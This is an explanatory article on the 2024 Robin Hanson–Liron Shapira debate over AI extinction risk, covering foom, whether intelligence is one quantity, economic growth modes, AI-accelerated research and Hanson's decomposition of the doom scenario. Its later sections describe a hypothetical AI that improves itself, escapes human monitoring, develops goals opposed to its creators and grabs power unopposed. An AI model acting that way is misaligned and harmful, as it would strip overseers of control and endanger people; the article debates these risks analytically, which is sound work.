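# The 2024 Robin Hanson–Liron Shapira Debate on AI Doom and Shapira's Post-Debate Analysis

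## The debate, what led to it and how it was reviewed

In July 2024 the economist Robin Hanson and the podcast host Liron Shapira debated for about two hours whether artificial intelligence is likely to drive humanity extinct in the near future. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Shapira put it near 50%. Four days after releasing the recording, Shapira published an analysis of the debate as a podcast episode and a written post. He attributed the disagreement to differing beliefs about whether intelligence is a single power that can rise far above the human level, and whether economic data would show the danger while there was still time to act.

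Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He had doubts about AI risk years before the 2024 debate. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that it was too early to put much effort into the problem, since people would understand it better later and the resources had other uses in the meantime.

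Shapira is an investor and entrepreneur who belongs to the community around the website LessWrong, whose members call themselves rationalists. In *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, the notes to the debate episode, Shapira (2024) describes Hanson as a legend in that community and "one of my biggest intellectual influences". Shapira also belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants AI development to stop for now. He both hosted the debate and argued one side of it on his show, Doom Debates, which was new that summer. He says the show's mission is to "raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" and to build a social infrastructure for good debate.

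Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all mental work. A superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, and alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira announced the debate on LessWrong, where he gave his own P(doom) as "on the order of 50%" and called Hanson's shockingly different. Hanson's was 1% or less, which means odds of at least 99 to 1 against doom. To move Hanson to Shapira's estimate, evidence would have to be about a hundred times more probable in a doomed world than in a safe one.

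### The argument before 2024

In 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. The exchange is now called the Foom debate, after the term for a rise in one AI system's abilities so fast that it leaves the rest of the world far behind. Yudkowsky expected this to happen because a program able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. He argued that past growth rates are a poor guide to the speed of such a loop, since the human brains behind that growth stayed much the same throughout. Hanson expected AI to advance as other technologies had, through many small innovations that firms copy and trade, so that the gains spread across the economy and no single project gets far ahead. Neither man persuaded the other. Shapira, whose position is close to Yudkowsky's, wanted his own debate with Hanson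 to be the authoritative follow-up, and possibly the last, since he believed Yudkowsky had given up on debating Hanson again.

Hanson and Shapira had already argued once in writing. In early March 2023, amid alarm over ChatGPT, Hanson restated his position in a blog post, "AI Risk, Again". He agreed that AI would probably transform the economy within the next few centuries. Judging by how long earlier economic transitions had lasted, he expected the change to take roughly a decade, which he thought would leave plenty of time for ordinary software testing to catch a system whose aims had gone wrong. He considered foom logically possible but wildly out of line with all prior experience.

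Shapira answered within days in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. His main complaint was that he could see the trend in Hanson's table of past growth eras but could not find a rule for inferring from it what AI will do. As an example, he asked whether the United States would kill every human on Earth if it accidentally dropped a single 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York City. A sensible forecaster would work out what that much energy does, and what happens to an economy with a 300-mile-wide hole in it. It would be odd to argue that extinction is less likely because economic transitions normally take years and the bomb would cause one in minutes, but Shapira asked what rules that argument out. He suspected that people who extrapolate trends do the causal analysis first, without admitting it. They then dismiss the economic trend as the wrong model for a freak event if the analysis has everyone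 dead within minutes, but apply it if the analysis has the economy limping on for ten years.

Shapira also discussed the best-known argument for the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases. In this example, a person expects a project to take a month, but similar projects have taken a year, and this one does too. Shapira took the example as a lesson about correcting for a known bias, but it did not persuade him that past trends can constrain expectations in general.

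One commenter objected that Shapira had called "my estimating rates from historical trends" arbitrary while offering no other basis for estimating them. The word "my" suggests that the commenter was probably Hanson. He said that Shapira was only appealing to uncertainty, and that the doom scenario needed several further assumptions that were unlikely to begin with. Someone, apparently Shapira, answered that the space of possible AIs contains designs that can plan their way to almost any outcome, that these designs are simple, and that he saw no reason why the path to the first of them should be long.

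It is a weak answer to that objection. Simple and powerful designs may well exist, but their existence does not determine how many years of work separate them from current systems, and the dispute was about the rate of progress. The bomb example has a related problem. Causal reasoning works better there because physicists know what bombs do, but nobody in 2023 had a comparable model of an AI improving itself. Still, Shapira's question deserved a reply and did not get one. Hanson's figure of a decade rests on a handful of past transitions, and the comment gives no rule for deciding whether AI belongs in the same series.

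The exchange was more productive on what Foom would require. Hanson had written that the runaway venture must keep its key innovation from everyone else, that the new system must overcome enormous internal coordination problems, and that it must be a full agent with its own goals, whereas most software is a tool. Shapira said Hanson's description of the doom scenario passed the "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that Hanson had stated his opponents' view as well as they would. He then replied that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch, that its powers would dwarf the difficulty of coordinating itself, and that a small modification would turn a superintelligent tool into an agent.

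A commenter pointed out that the first two of these replies assume the superintelligence already exists. An AI becomes dominant only after Foom, so its dominance cannot explain why its owners failed to notice the early growth. Another commenter had a better explanation, which doesn't require a superintelligence. They argued that developers had no agreed measure of dangerous capability and no mechanism to halt a training run when a model crossed a threshold, and that a company with rivals close behind might carry on even after a halt. Someone else challenged Hanson's faith in testing by citing two security flaws, Heartbleed and Log4Shell, which went unnoticed in software used across the internet for about two and seven years respectively.

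Hanson's point about coordination also drew a good reply in the LessWrong discussion of his own post. A commenter there, in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, noted that training can directly alter every part of a neural network to serve one objective, which no firm can do to its staff. The commenter suggested that Microsoft would be far more powerful if its chief executive could link the share price to changes in each employee's brain.

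### July 2024

In *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (Shapira, 2024), a 49-minute episode from 5 July, Shapira publicly went through his outline for the debate topic by topic, from AI timelines and what current systems could not yet do to the "warning shot" that would make Hanson worry. He spent about eleven minutes on the outside view and extrapolating trends and only about three on whether alignment is feasible, so he evidently foresaw which topic would give him more trouble. He also held a practice debate in which he argued Hanson's side, as his own Ideological Turing Test, and conceded afterwards that it had not fully prepared him for Hanson's actual answers.

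The debate came out on 8 July and runs 129 minutes. Hanson and Shapira discussed timelines for about the first 15 minutes and economic growth for the next 12, then turned to outside and inside views (an inside view is based on how the thing itself works). Later they covered culture and the evolution of the human brain, whether alignment is feasible, and whether AIs would respect laws that protect humans.

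Shapira's 71-minute analysis, *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024), followed on 12 July. In the episode notes, he asked whether the debate had isolated the cruxes and answered, "I actually think we did!" A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if they gave it up. The longest part of the episode, at more than ten minutes, covers Hanson's forecasting method, which Shapira had also criticized in 2023.

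The written version of the analysis is the easiest way into the debate, but it needs to be read with some care. It prints about 30% of what the two men said, lightly edited. Shapira chose the excerpts he considered most substantive and followed them with counterarguments he had worked out over five hours with the recording. Hanson had to answer live, and the analysis includes no reply from him to those counterarguments. In his announcement, Shapira recommended this version over the full debate for most casually interested readers. The first full transcript was hard to read because it lacked speaker names and was poorly punctuated. After a LessWrong reader complained, Shapira posted a better one and updated the link in his announcement.

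This doesn't mean the selection is unfair. Shapira included exchanges that don't help his case, such as one in which Hanson cheerfully admits to a lot of uncertainty and then asks why that should translate into a 50% chance of everyone dying within a generation. The bias is in the rebuttals, which set Shapira's prepared arguments against Hanson's improvised ones. A prepared argument will usually look stronger, whoever is right.

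### What viewers, Hanson and LessWrong made of it

Shapira said that viewers on YouTube and Twitter mostly thought it was a good debate. Their main complaint was that it felt like an interview, because Shapira asked many questions about Hanson's worldview, pressed him less hard than he presses other guests, and said too little about his own position. Shapira accepted much of this. He said that most guests hold a few loosely connected beliefs, which he can learn quickly and then attack. Hanson's beliefs, he said, support one another and are accompanied by studies, so Shapira needed far longer to understand what he was arguing against. He estimated that his arguments in the debate were about 60% as good as they could have been if he had been able to pause and think.

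Shapira says that in his debates he tries to get the guest to agree on what the crux is and what evidence would settle it. He says he does not try to win or to convert the guest, which he considers unrealistic. His aim is sensible for a two-hour conversation between people who start 50 percentage points apart. By this standard, the July debate was only a partial success, because Shapira named the cruxes in the analysis by himself, after the debate.

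Much like the viewers, Hanson complained at the end that he had not heard enough of Shapira's position, and he asked for a short essay setting out the feared scenario. Shapira answered that doom is the default position, so the burden of proof falls on people who expect things to go well, and that AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI risk, already collects counterarguments to their arguments.

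That does not meet the request. Hanson wanted a sequence of steps to which he could attach probabilities, and replies to objections, however many, do not provide one. Calling doom the default does not help either, since the two men disagree about whether it is. The 2023 comment thread had reached the same impasse, with one side asking for a positive case and the other asking why it should have to make one. Shapira has since gone some way towards making that case. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, he broke his view into three claims: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. Audience members then challenged him on each in turn.

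The debate got little response on LessWrong in 2024. The announcement drew four comments, three about the transcript and one calling Hanson's view of cultural accumulation "kind of silly". Shapira's analysis got a better response. Its longest comment addressed his statement that, to get Hanson worried about AI doom, he would need to convince him that he should be tracking a different metric. The commenter suggested that Shapira could instead accept Hanson's metric, the share of jobs that machines do, and give him reasons to expect that share to rise sooner.

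The same commenter thought that Hanson had been uncooperative in the thought experiments. When Shapira described an AI that outclasses everyone, Hanson fell back on a world with billions of rival AIs that would check one another. The commenter saw no reason to assume that AIs could not coordinate, since tens of millions of people manage to do so as a single state. The commenter gave Hanson more credit than his critics usually do for wanting to wait for concrete systems before trying to control them. The builders of the atomic bomb worked out many of their safeguards as they built prototypes and ran into problems. A laboratory could likewise study a powerful model before release, give it no authority to act, and train several people to examine it without following its directions. If Hanson meant only that the world should release such systems and deal with the consequences, the commenter found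 little comfort in that. Someone, evidently Shapira, replied that nuclear weapons and biosafety are poor models of success because humanity had got through partly by luck.

Another reader asked Shapira whether any arguments could lower his P(doom). He described a few developments that might. Governments could treat AI as an emergency and coordinate a pause, though he thought that would probably gain only a few years. Alignment could turn out to be easier than it looks, which he considered unlikely. The most likely possibility, he wrote, was a discovery that current AI is much further from human intelligence than it seems, by fifty years or more, as Hanson appeared to believe. Alignment research would then have a better chance of working in time.

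## Whether one mind could become far more capable than humanity

Shapira opened the debate by arguing that AI companies are close to building a superintelligence, that nobody is close to knowing how to align or control one, and that this combination bodes badly for humanity. His argument relies on his view that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers could quickly raise far above the human level inside one system. If he is right, one AI could outmanoeuvre everyone else put together. Hanson doubts that any such quantity exists, so he does not expect any one AI to get that far ahead.

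### Shapira's case for headroom

Shapira calls this quantity optimization power, the ability to bring about a chosen outcome by picking actions now that lead to it later. A system has more of it if it can hit a narrower target among all possible futures. He tracks both its breadth, or how many domains AI has entered, and its depth, or how well AI performs in each. In 2024 his example of depth was Waymo's driverless cars, which he believed were about ten times safer than human drivers in San Francisco. His example of breadth was language models that could take any question in English.

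Shapira then asked Hanson to imagine an AI with "goal-completeness", a term he had coined. Such an AI accepts any goal, including any physical state of the world, and works out how to reach it. A chess program is not goal-complete, because it is designed only for chess. Shapira argued that once a goal-complete AI exists, the only thing left to improve is the quality of its plans. He expected machines to become as good at achieving goals in the real world as the program Stockfish is at chess, very plausibly within three to ten years and within thirty at most.

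In his post-debate analysis, Shapira said that even if an AI took years or decades to become far more capable than humanity, that would still be fast enough for doom, unless people could align the AI and catch up in intelligence themselves.

Shapira's main evidence that intelligence can rise well above the human level is the evolution of the human brain. It grew quickly after the human line split from the other apes, and humans now score highest of all animals on the encephalization quotient, which measures how unusually large a brain is for the animal's body mass. Shapira thinks the growth stopped because of outside limits. Pregnancy and infancy can last only so long, and the mother's pelvis has to be narrow enough for walking and wide enough for birth. Many babies died in childbirth, so bigger heads evidently had benefits large enough to outweigh those deaths. He infers that larger brains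 were still bringing large gains when the growth stopped, and that a machine without these limits could go further.

He also argued that when people build machines to do something animals do, the machines tend to outperform the animals by a wide margin, as they have in transport. At the June 2026 conference in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) added that intelligence cannot inherently need enormous power, since the human brain runs on 20 watts, and that engineers have already built solar panels that capture sunlight more efficiently than a leaf does. His challenger there had also suggested that intelligence might be less like power than like the smoothness of a polished ball, in which case people might already be close to the maximum. Shapira's reply addressed energy but not this comparison.

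The possibility that one mind could become far more capable than humanity deserved an answer, because the evidence from brain evolution does not rule it out. The brain grew despite the burden it imposed, which shows that a slightly bigger brain helped an ape living in a band of other apes, but not how much a brain ten times better would help. Chess is better evidence for Shapira, since programs play far above the best humans, who were clearly nowhere near the limit.

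The transport example supports Shapira on how far capability could rise but not on how fast, since machines took generations to far outperform the horse. Hanson used the same technology to make nearly the opposite point in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He recalled a record of the best railway locomotives from about 1800 onwards, in which performance rises fairly smoothly and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain.

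Hanson objected in the debate that better transport doesn't make transport much easier to improve, whereas Shapira needed a factor whose improvement makes further improvement easier. Shapira answered that they could set self-improvement aside, since evolution had enlarged the brain without it. That reply supports only a weaker claim, because evolution took a few million years to do this, while Shapira had just suggested that optimization power might rise very far within about a year.

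### Culture and brains

Hanson readily granted "enormous headroom in capacity" and expected humanity's descendants to be vastly more able in many ways, but he did not accept that intelligence is a separable part of that capacity. When Shapira described optimization power as a dimension that could rise on its own, Hanson asked, "Why isn't that just a summary of our overall capacities?" Hanson's essay "The Betterness Explosion", which Shapira has linked to for his listeners, has an ironic title, since nobody expects betterness itself to explode. It begins with the billions of people who struggle each year to make a few things a bit better.

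In the 2019 interview, Hanson described intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them good for only some tasks. He argued that most of the value of tools in industry, schooling and firms' knowledge lies in the specific ones, and he saw no reason for minds to be different. He suggested that people who disagree tend to think of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, and assume that he must have had about five mental tools that were better than other people's, when he could have had 100,000.

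Hanson argues that culture, rather than intelligence, put humans ahead. He defines culture as the ability to notice what others do, pick out what is worth copying and copy it successfully. He told AI Impacts that a human who grew up without it would not be much more able than a chimpanzee. Growth, in his view, comes from innovation, which combines invention with diffusion (the spread of inventions to new users), and diffusion usually matters more. He said the farming era, for example, innovated quickly because innovations spread quickly. He therefore expects the whole world economy to speed up together, rather than one part pulling far ahead.

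Shapira put culture on the second level of a three-level scheme from the 2008 Foom debate. The top level holds the dominant optimization processes, namely natural selection, human brains and eventually AGI. The second holds improvements to those processes, such as sex, writing and science, and the third holds ordinary innovations such as the light bulb. Hanson did not accept the distinction between the top two levels and saw no reason to rank culture below evolution through DNA.

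Hanson has the better of this exchange. Natural selection works because useful variations spread through a population and accumulate, without a mind or a location, which makes it much more like culture than like a brain. A scheme that ranks natural selection at the top can't rank culture lower merely because culture is spread across many heads. Shapira's stronger argument is that culture amounts to "multiple brains passing notes", and that each idea still has to make sense inside one of them. He added that a superintelligence would probably have no culture, since culture helps only an agent that depends on others. That would be true of an AI that already outclassed everyone, but Hanson doubts that such an AI will exist.

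Hanson then said that apes could have done science if they had had culture. Shapira asked whether a modern ape could become a scientist if it grew up in a virtual-reality headset, inside a perfect simulation of an enlightened ape society. Hanson said no, because culture is a capacity that apes lack. On that definition, an ape with culture would have a different brain from any real ape, so both men believe that something in the individual brain had to change first, but they differ over how much. Hanson told AI Impacts that modest gains in watching, imitating, controlling the hands and making distinct sounds were probably enough to cross a threshold, since chimpanzee and human brains look much the same in fine detail.

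Shapira objected that an ape could copy physicists perfectly and still never come up with relativity. This understates Hanson's definition, which includes working out what is worth copying, but someone still has to come up with an idea before others can copy it.

Shapira did better when he asked about brain size. Hanson had said that a brain a quarter of the human size might have supported culture just as well, so Shapira asked why evolution kept enlarging it. Hanson offered the social brain hypothesis, on which complicated group life rewarded "more clever analysis of our social strategic situations", and added that bigger brains probably also made better use of culture. Shapira argued in his analysis that if as much as three quarters of the brain exists for clever analysis, the same faculty could design a better tool, and it begins to look like the general intelligence that Hanson would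 not name. Hanson could reply that skill at reading rivals is one more special tool, but he would then have to explain how it became so useful for physics.

In 2023, a commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* had cited evidence on this question that went beyond the two men's intuitions. The comment addressed Yudkowsky's argument that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in the brain's algorithms. Yudkowsky reasoned that if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a person, evolution would have done so much sooner, because organ size can change quickly. Two books had persuaded the commenter that this argument was very wrong. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* presents evidence that humans are unique mainly because they transmit knowledge better, and that they did not stumble on anything resembling a core of general intelligence.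 Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Advantage* shows that large primates already have brains nearly as big as they can feed, and spend more than eight hours a day finding and eating food. The commenter concluded that culture mattered most and, on inconclusive evidence, that brain size probably came second and new algorithms last.

Henrich's evidence favours Hanson. Herculano-Houzel's helps Shapira more than the commenter allowed, since it suggests that food supply, as well as childbirth, limited brain size, so brains may have stopped growing even though larger ones would still have been useful. The ranking of size above algorithms also weakens the hope that superintelligence must wait for a deep discovery, because a company can build a bigger network by buying more chips.

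### The arguments Shapira added afterwards

Shapira worked out three further arguments while preparing his analysis. One uses Hanson's own model, in which growth depends more on diffusion than on invention. Shapira wrote that if an AI had more computing power and better algorithms than all of humanity, one part of it could pass an innovation to another in under a millisecond. Diffusion time would fall to zero, and Hanson's model would then predict an explosion.

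The argument has some merit, since people take years to learn what other people know, while a company can copy an improved AI model onto thousands of machines at once. But the AI in the example already exceeds humanity, which is the point in dispute. The conclusion is also too strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each innovation builds on the last, and that each takes two years to invent and eight to spread. Instant diffusion would make progress five times faster, but any further speedup would have to come from faster invention. Shapira said that invention would be vastly faster too, but that depends on his original claim about intelligence, which the diffusion argument was supposed to support.

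The second argument concerns Einstein, who produced special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915. Shapira called him a "one-man optimization accumulator" and thought it strange to credit the culture of physics with work that went on in one head. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that innovations accumulate only across many people, but it does little to answer Hanson, whose claim is about what made such work possible. Einstein started from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and later relied on geometry that mathematicians had developed in the previous century. Among foragers, the same brain would have produced neither theory of relativity. The example does show that differences between brains can matter a great deal among people who share a culture. Shapira needs that premise, and Hanson's emphasis on copying tends to obscure it.

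AlphaZero, the DeepMind program, is the best of the three examples. It learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and soon played better than any human. Shapira imagined someone in 1970 arguing that people play chess well because of culture, since they write books of openings, study one another's games and pass on the lessons. That would have sounded sensible, but AlphaZero shows that a skill people acquire through culture does not always require culture. Hanson's history of how humans became capable therefore cannot by itself show how machines must become capable.

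It is harder to say how far this extends beyond chess. A chess program is given the exact rules, can easily play millions of games and receives the result of each one. Hanson had made a similar point in 2019 about AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that played the board game Go. He admitted that it was an unusually large advance, though no larger than others in 70 years of computing, and said that experienced researchers could list the assumptions that had made the problem easier. He recalled that people in the 1960s had thought a machine able to play chess could do anything.

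General AI systems have since developed in a way that partly supports each man's view. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) attributes the intelligence of modern AI mostly to one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the field's many other techniques as mostly ways of harnessing the result. This account is much closer to Shapira's view of intelligence as a single quantity than to a view of it as a collection of separately built tools. But much of the data is human writing, so these systems, unlike AlphaZero, begin by absorbing the culture that Hanson considers humanity's superpower.

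*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. This stage applies AlphaZero's method to a wider range of tasks, and the method has proved far more general than Hanson's remarks about AlphaGo suggested.

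### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2019 Hanson said that examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a good candidate for such an innovation. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

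The innovation also seems to have spread between companies, as Hanson would expect. nostalgebraist (2024) discussed a later report of acceleration at Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asked why it could not be the same advance in reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year or so later.

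The important case for Shapira is an AI that improves AI, because each gain could help produce the next inside one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up AI research and describes their performance as still uneven.

Shapira could point to the speed-up, and Hanson to the unevenness, which one would expect if ability consists of many separate skills. The unevenness does not settle much, because a general ability can also rise quickly while some tasks remain harder than others, as they do for people. The limits on autonomy matter more. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that, in OpenAI's earlier figures, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention at least once. Agents did little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but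 they also had much more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the agents.

The most striking numbers concern pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed data that OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

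On Shapira's model, the early part of a runaway process could look like this, with a single measure of how well a simple training process is working improving abruptly just as AI takes over more of the research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation. gw pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had would produce the same abrupt improvement. gw presented this as the default explanation, without insisting that it was true.

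The older data fit gw's account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the measure barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was clearly much more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from work done after pretraining. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a period of recovery with one in which pretraining had nearly stalled. Mowshowitz also reported, but doubted, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement.

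Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain the mismatch. Until someone confirms this hypothesis, the loss curve is weak evidence that one system's general ability has begun runaway growth, and Hanson could reasonably attribute it to a company catching up.

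A better test would separate AI's contribution to research from everything else, but this is difficult. METR (2026) noted in July that crediting a capability gain to AI research requires first subtracting the effects of human work and extra computing power, and that the gain becomes visible only once a finished model has it. In April, METR (2026) found another problem in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents had contributed improvements, but the ideas might already have been in published papers or code that the agents had trained on. In Hanson's terms, an agent that applies someone else's idea is spreading an innovation, while Shapira's scenario requires agents that also invent faster than the rest of the world can.

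The people best placed to judge this work at AI companies, which have reasons to withhold what they know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Hanson had argued in 2023 that a runaway project would have to keep its key innovations from everyone else. Anthropic is trying to keep at least some of its innovations secret, which also prevents outsiders from checking how far ahead they have put the company.

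## Why Hanson puts the risk below 1%

Hanson expects AI to speed up the world economy enormously, but he doubts that any one AI project could get far ahead of the rest. He puts the risk of extinction below 1% for three reasons. Large parts of the world advanced together in past economic revolutions, a takeover by one AI would need many unlikely things to happen at once, and competition and law already protect people from organisations far more capable than they are.

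### Growth modes

Hanson sees economic history as a sequence of growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits this idea to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. No economic records exist for most of that time, so the older estimates come from population figures and the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. His preferred model has three modes.

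| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The economy actually doubles about every 15 years, or grows about 4.7% a year. Hanson said this differs from the table because the change from farming to industry is slow and still under way.

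If the next jump were about as large as the earlier ones, this model would give a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson used rounder figures. He wrote that farming sped up growth about 250 times and industry about 60 times, and he predicted a doubling time of a week to a month. Applied to 15 years, those factors give about three weeks to three months. His predicted range fits the 6.3-year figure better. In the 2024 debate, his main scenario was a fall from 15 years to two months. An economy that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year.

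Hanson's post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* proposes a cause of explosive economic growth. Factories can double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers, who take many years to raise. If machines could replace almost all workers, factories could make the workers too, and the economy might double every month or so. Economists call this an AK model, because output is a constant, A, times capital, K. Growth does not slow as capital accumulates, because the supply of labour grows with it. This explosion needs AI about as capable as people, but not a superintelligence or an AI that redesigns itself.

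In the same post, Hanson uses history to argue against an intelligence explosion. Thousands of factors affect growth, so there are millions of possible feedback loops among them, but growth has sped up that much only about five times. Anyone who singles out the loop in which smart AI builds smarter AI therefore needs a strong reason. Hanson added that this loop cannot start until machines are at least as smart as people, by which time factories would already be making labour in the form of machines. That order is not assured, because coding agents at OpenAI already speed up AI research while machines are still far from replacing almost all workers.

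Hanson also tested his models using only data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that world product would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. He concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term accelerating trend. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a researcher who had built a model of long-run growth wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. The two-month figure is therefore best taken as a sign that very fast growth is possible, which Shapira accepts, and it doesn't indicate who would survive that growth.

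### Whether the world speeds up together

Hanson is reassured because he thinks it is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole for long. Small parts grow mainly by trading with everyone else, and the civilisations that pulled ahead later declined. The world as a whole has had the longest runs of steady growth, so he thinks the safest prediction is that the whole world will accelerate together.

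Shapira replied that only the human world has been accelerating. Apes are losing their habitat, and horses stopped sharing in economic growth once people stopped using them for transport. He argued that people with an IQ of 80 share in the growth of a world that also contains people with an IQ of 120 because they can do jobs with market value and because other people care about them. If AI took away those jobs, he said, their share would depend on whether AIs cared about them too.

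Hanson's own account of farming supports Shapira's argument here. A few of the roughly four million foragers settled down, and their communities soon made up most of the world's population. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point in 2023, estimating that the human line began with a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, farming with at most a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry with a few million in Britain. The other early human species and nearly all foragers have since disappeared.

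The equation in the 1998 paper is another reason to worry. Hanson combined an old mode of size *x* with a new one of size *y* as (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a). When *a* is above 1, the new mode mostly substitutes for the old one and the change is sharp, and when it is below 1, the two help each other and the change is gradual. He estimated *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry. An economy in which machines replace almost all workers sounds much more like the arrival of farming than that of industry. The foragers' history is not encouraging, although the equation describes only how sharp a transition is, not what happens to the people in the older economy.

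Hanson answers the comparison with horses by pointing out that people own property. In the 2008 article he accepted that most people could not live on their wages if machines took over every task. But the wealth of those who owned land or businesses that supply machines would grow about as fast as the economy, and a small part of it would keep humans in comfort. Discussing people without such assets in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he wrote that most humans might starve after a sudden transition unless there was enough charity. He therefore recommended buying insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs. All of this assumes that AIs would go on respecting human property, so Hanson's argument from economic history depends on his argument from law.

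Shapira also objected to the horizontal axis of Hanson's graphs. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, he thought that past growth rates reflected an unchanging human brain. He proposed plotting output against optimization power, since AGI would begin to change that as well. Two equations illustrate the difference. If output *Y* grows at a constant rate *g*, then d*Y*/d*t* = *gY*, and output doubles at fixed intervals. If more output instead increases optimization power, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to output, then d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*². Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and output reaches infinity in a finite time unless something limits it.

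Hanson answered that many things had changed in every earlier era, and that each transition relaxed some limiting factor. He argued that higher intelligence could be another such change, and that he could still use time as the axis. In his post-debate analysis, Shapira accepted that this was possible but still thought it pretty likely that AI would grow faster than a two-month exponential.

The simple runaway curve has a poor record. When Hanson fitted one to world product, its average error was 10%, against 1.7% for his preferred model, and it reached infinity in 2004. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Shapira has no data for his own graph and no agreed unit for its horizontal axis, though he could fairly say that nobody was redesigning brains in the years the earlier curves covered.

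### Seven assumptions

In the debate Hanson described the doom scenario as "a whole bunch of elements, each of which is kind of unlikely". Shapira's analysis sets them out as seven assumptions:

1. A weak system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor it and stop it.
3. Its abilities improve across many domains.
4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It does not serve its creators or other human masters.
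6. Its values have changed from those of its creators.
7. No other AI notices its grab for power and opposes it.

Shapira reconstructed how Hanson gets below 1% by giving each of the seven assumptions a 50% chance and treating them as independent, which makes the chance of all seven 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. The result is sensitive to the inputs, rising to 2.8% at 60% each. Assumptions 5 and 6 also nearly count the same thing twice, since an AI whose values have moved away from its creators' is unlikely to keep serving them. Merging the two at 50% doubles the original result to 1.6%.

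Shapira called this a known trick, because anyone can make a position look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. He said he could equally argue that safety requires many things, such as excellent security at AI companies and regulators who can pause AI at the dangerous moments. Hanson replied that Shapira would have to show how choices that look independent are natural consequences of one another, and identify "the underlying event" that makes them all happen together.

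The demand is reasonable, and a good answer would change the estimate a great deal. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other six has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the total from the same seven assumptions is 0.5 × 0.9^6, or about 27%.

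In his analysis, Shapira offered a sudden gain in ability as a common cause. If a system has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with human values, he argued, monitoring has probably already failed somewhere. The same gain would help explain why rival AIs could not stop the system. It does much less to explain why the system would have its own goals, or why those goals would be bad for people.

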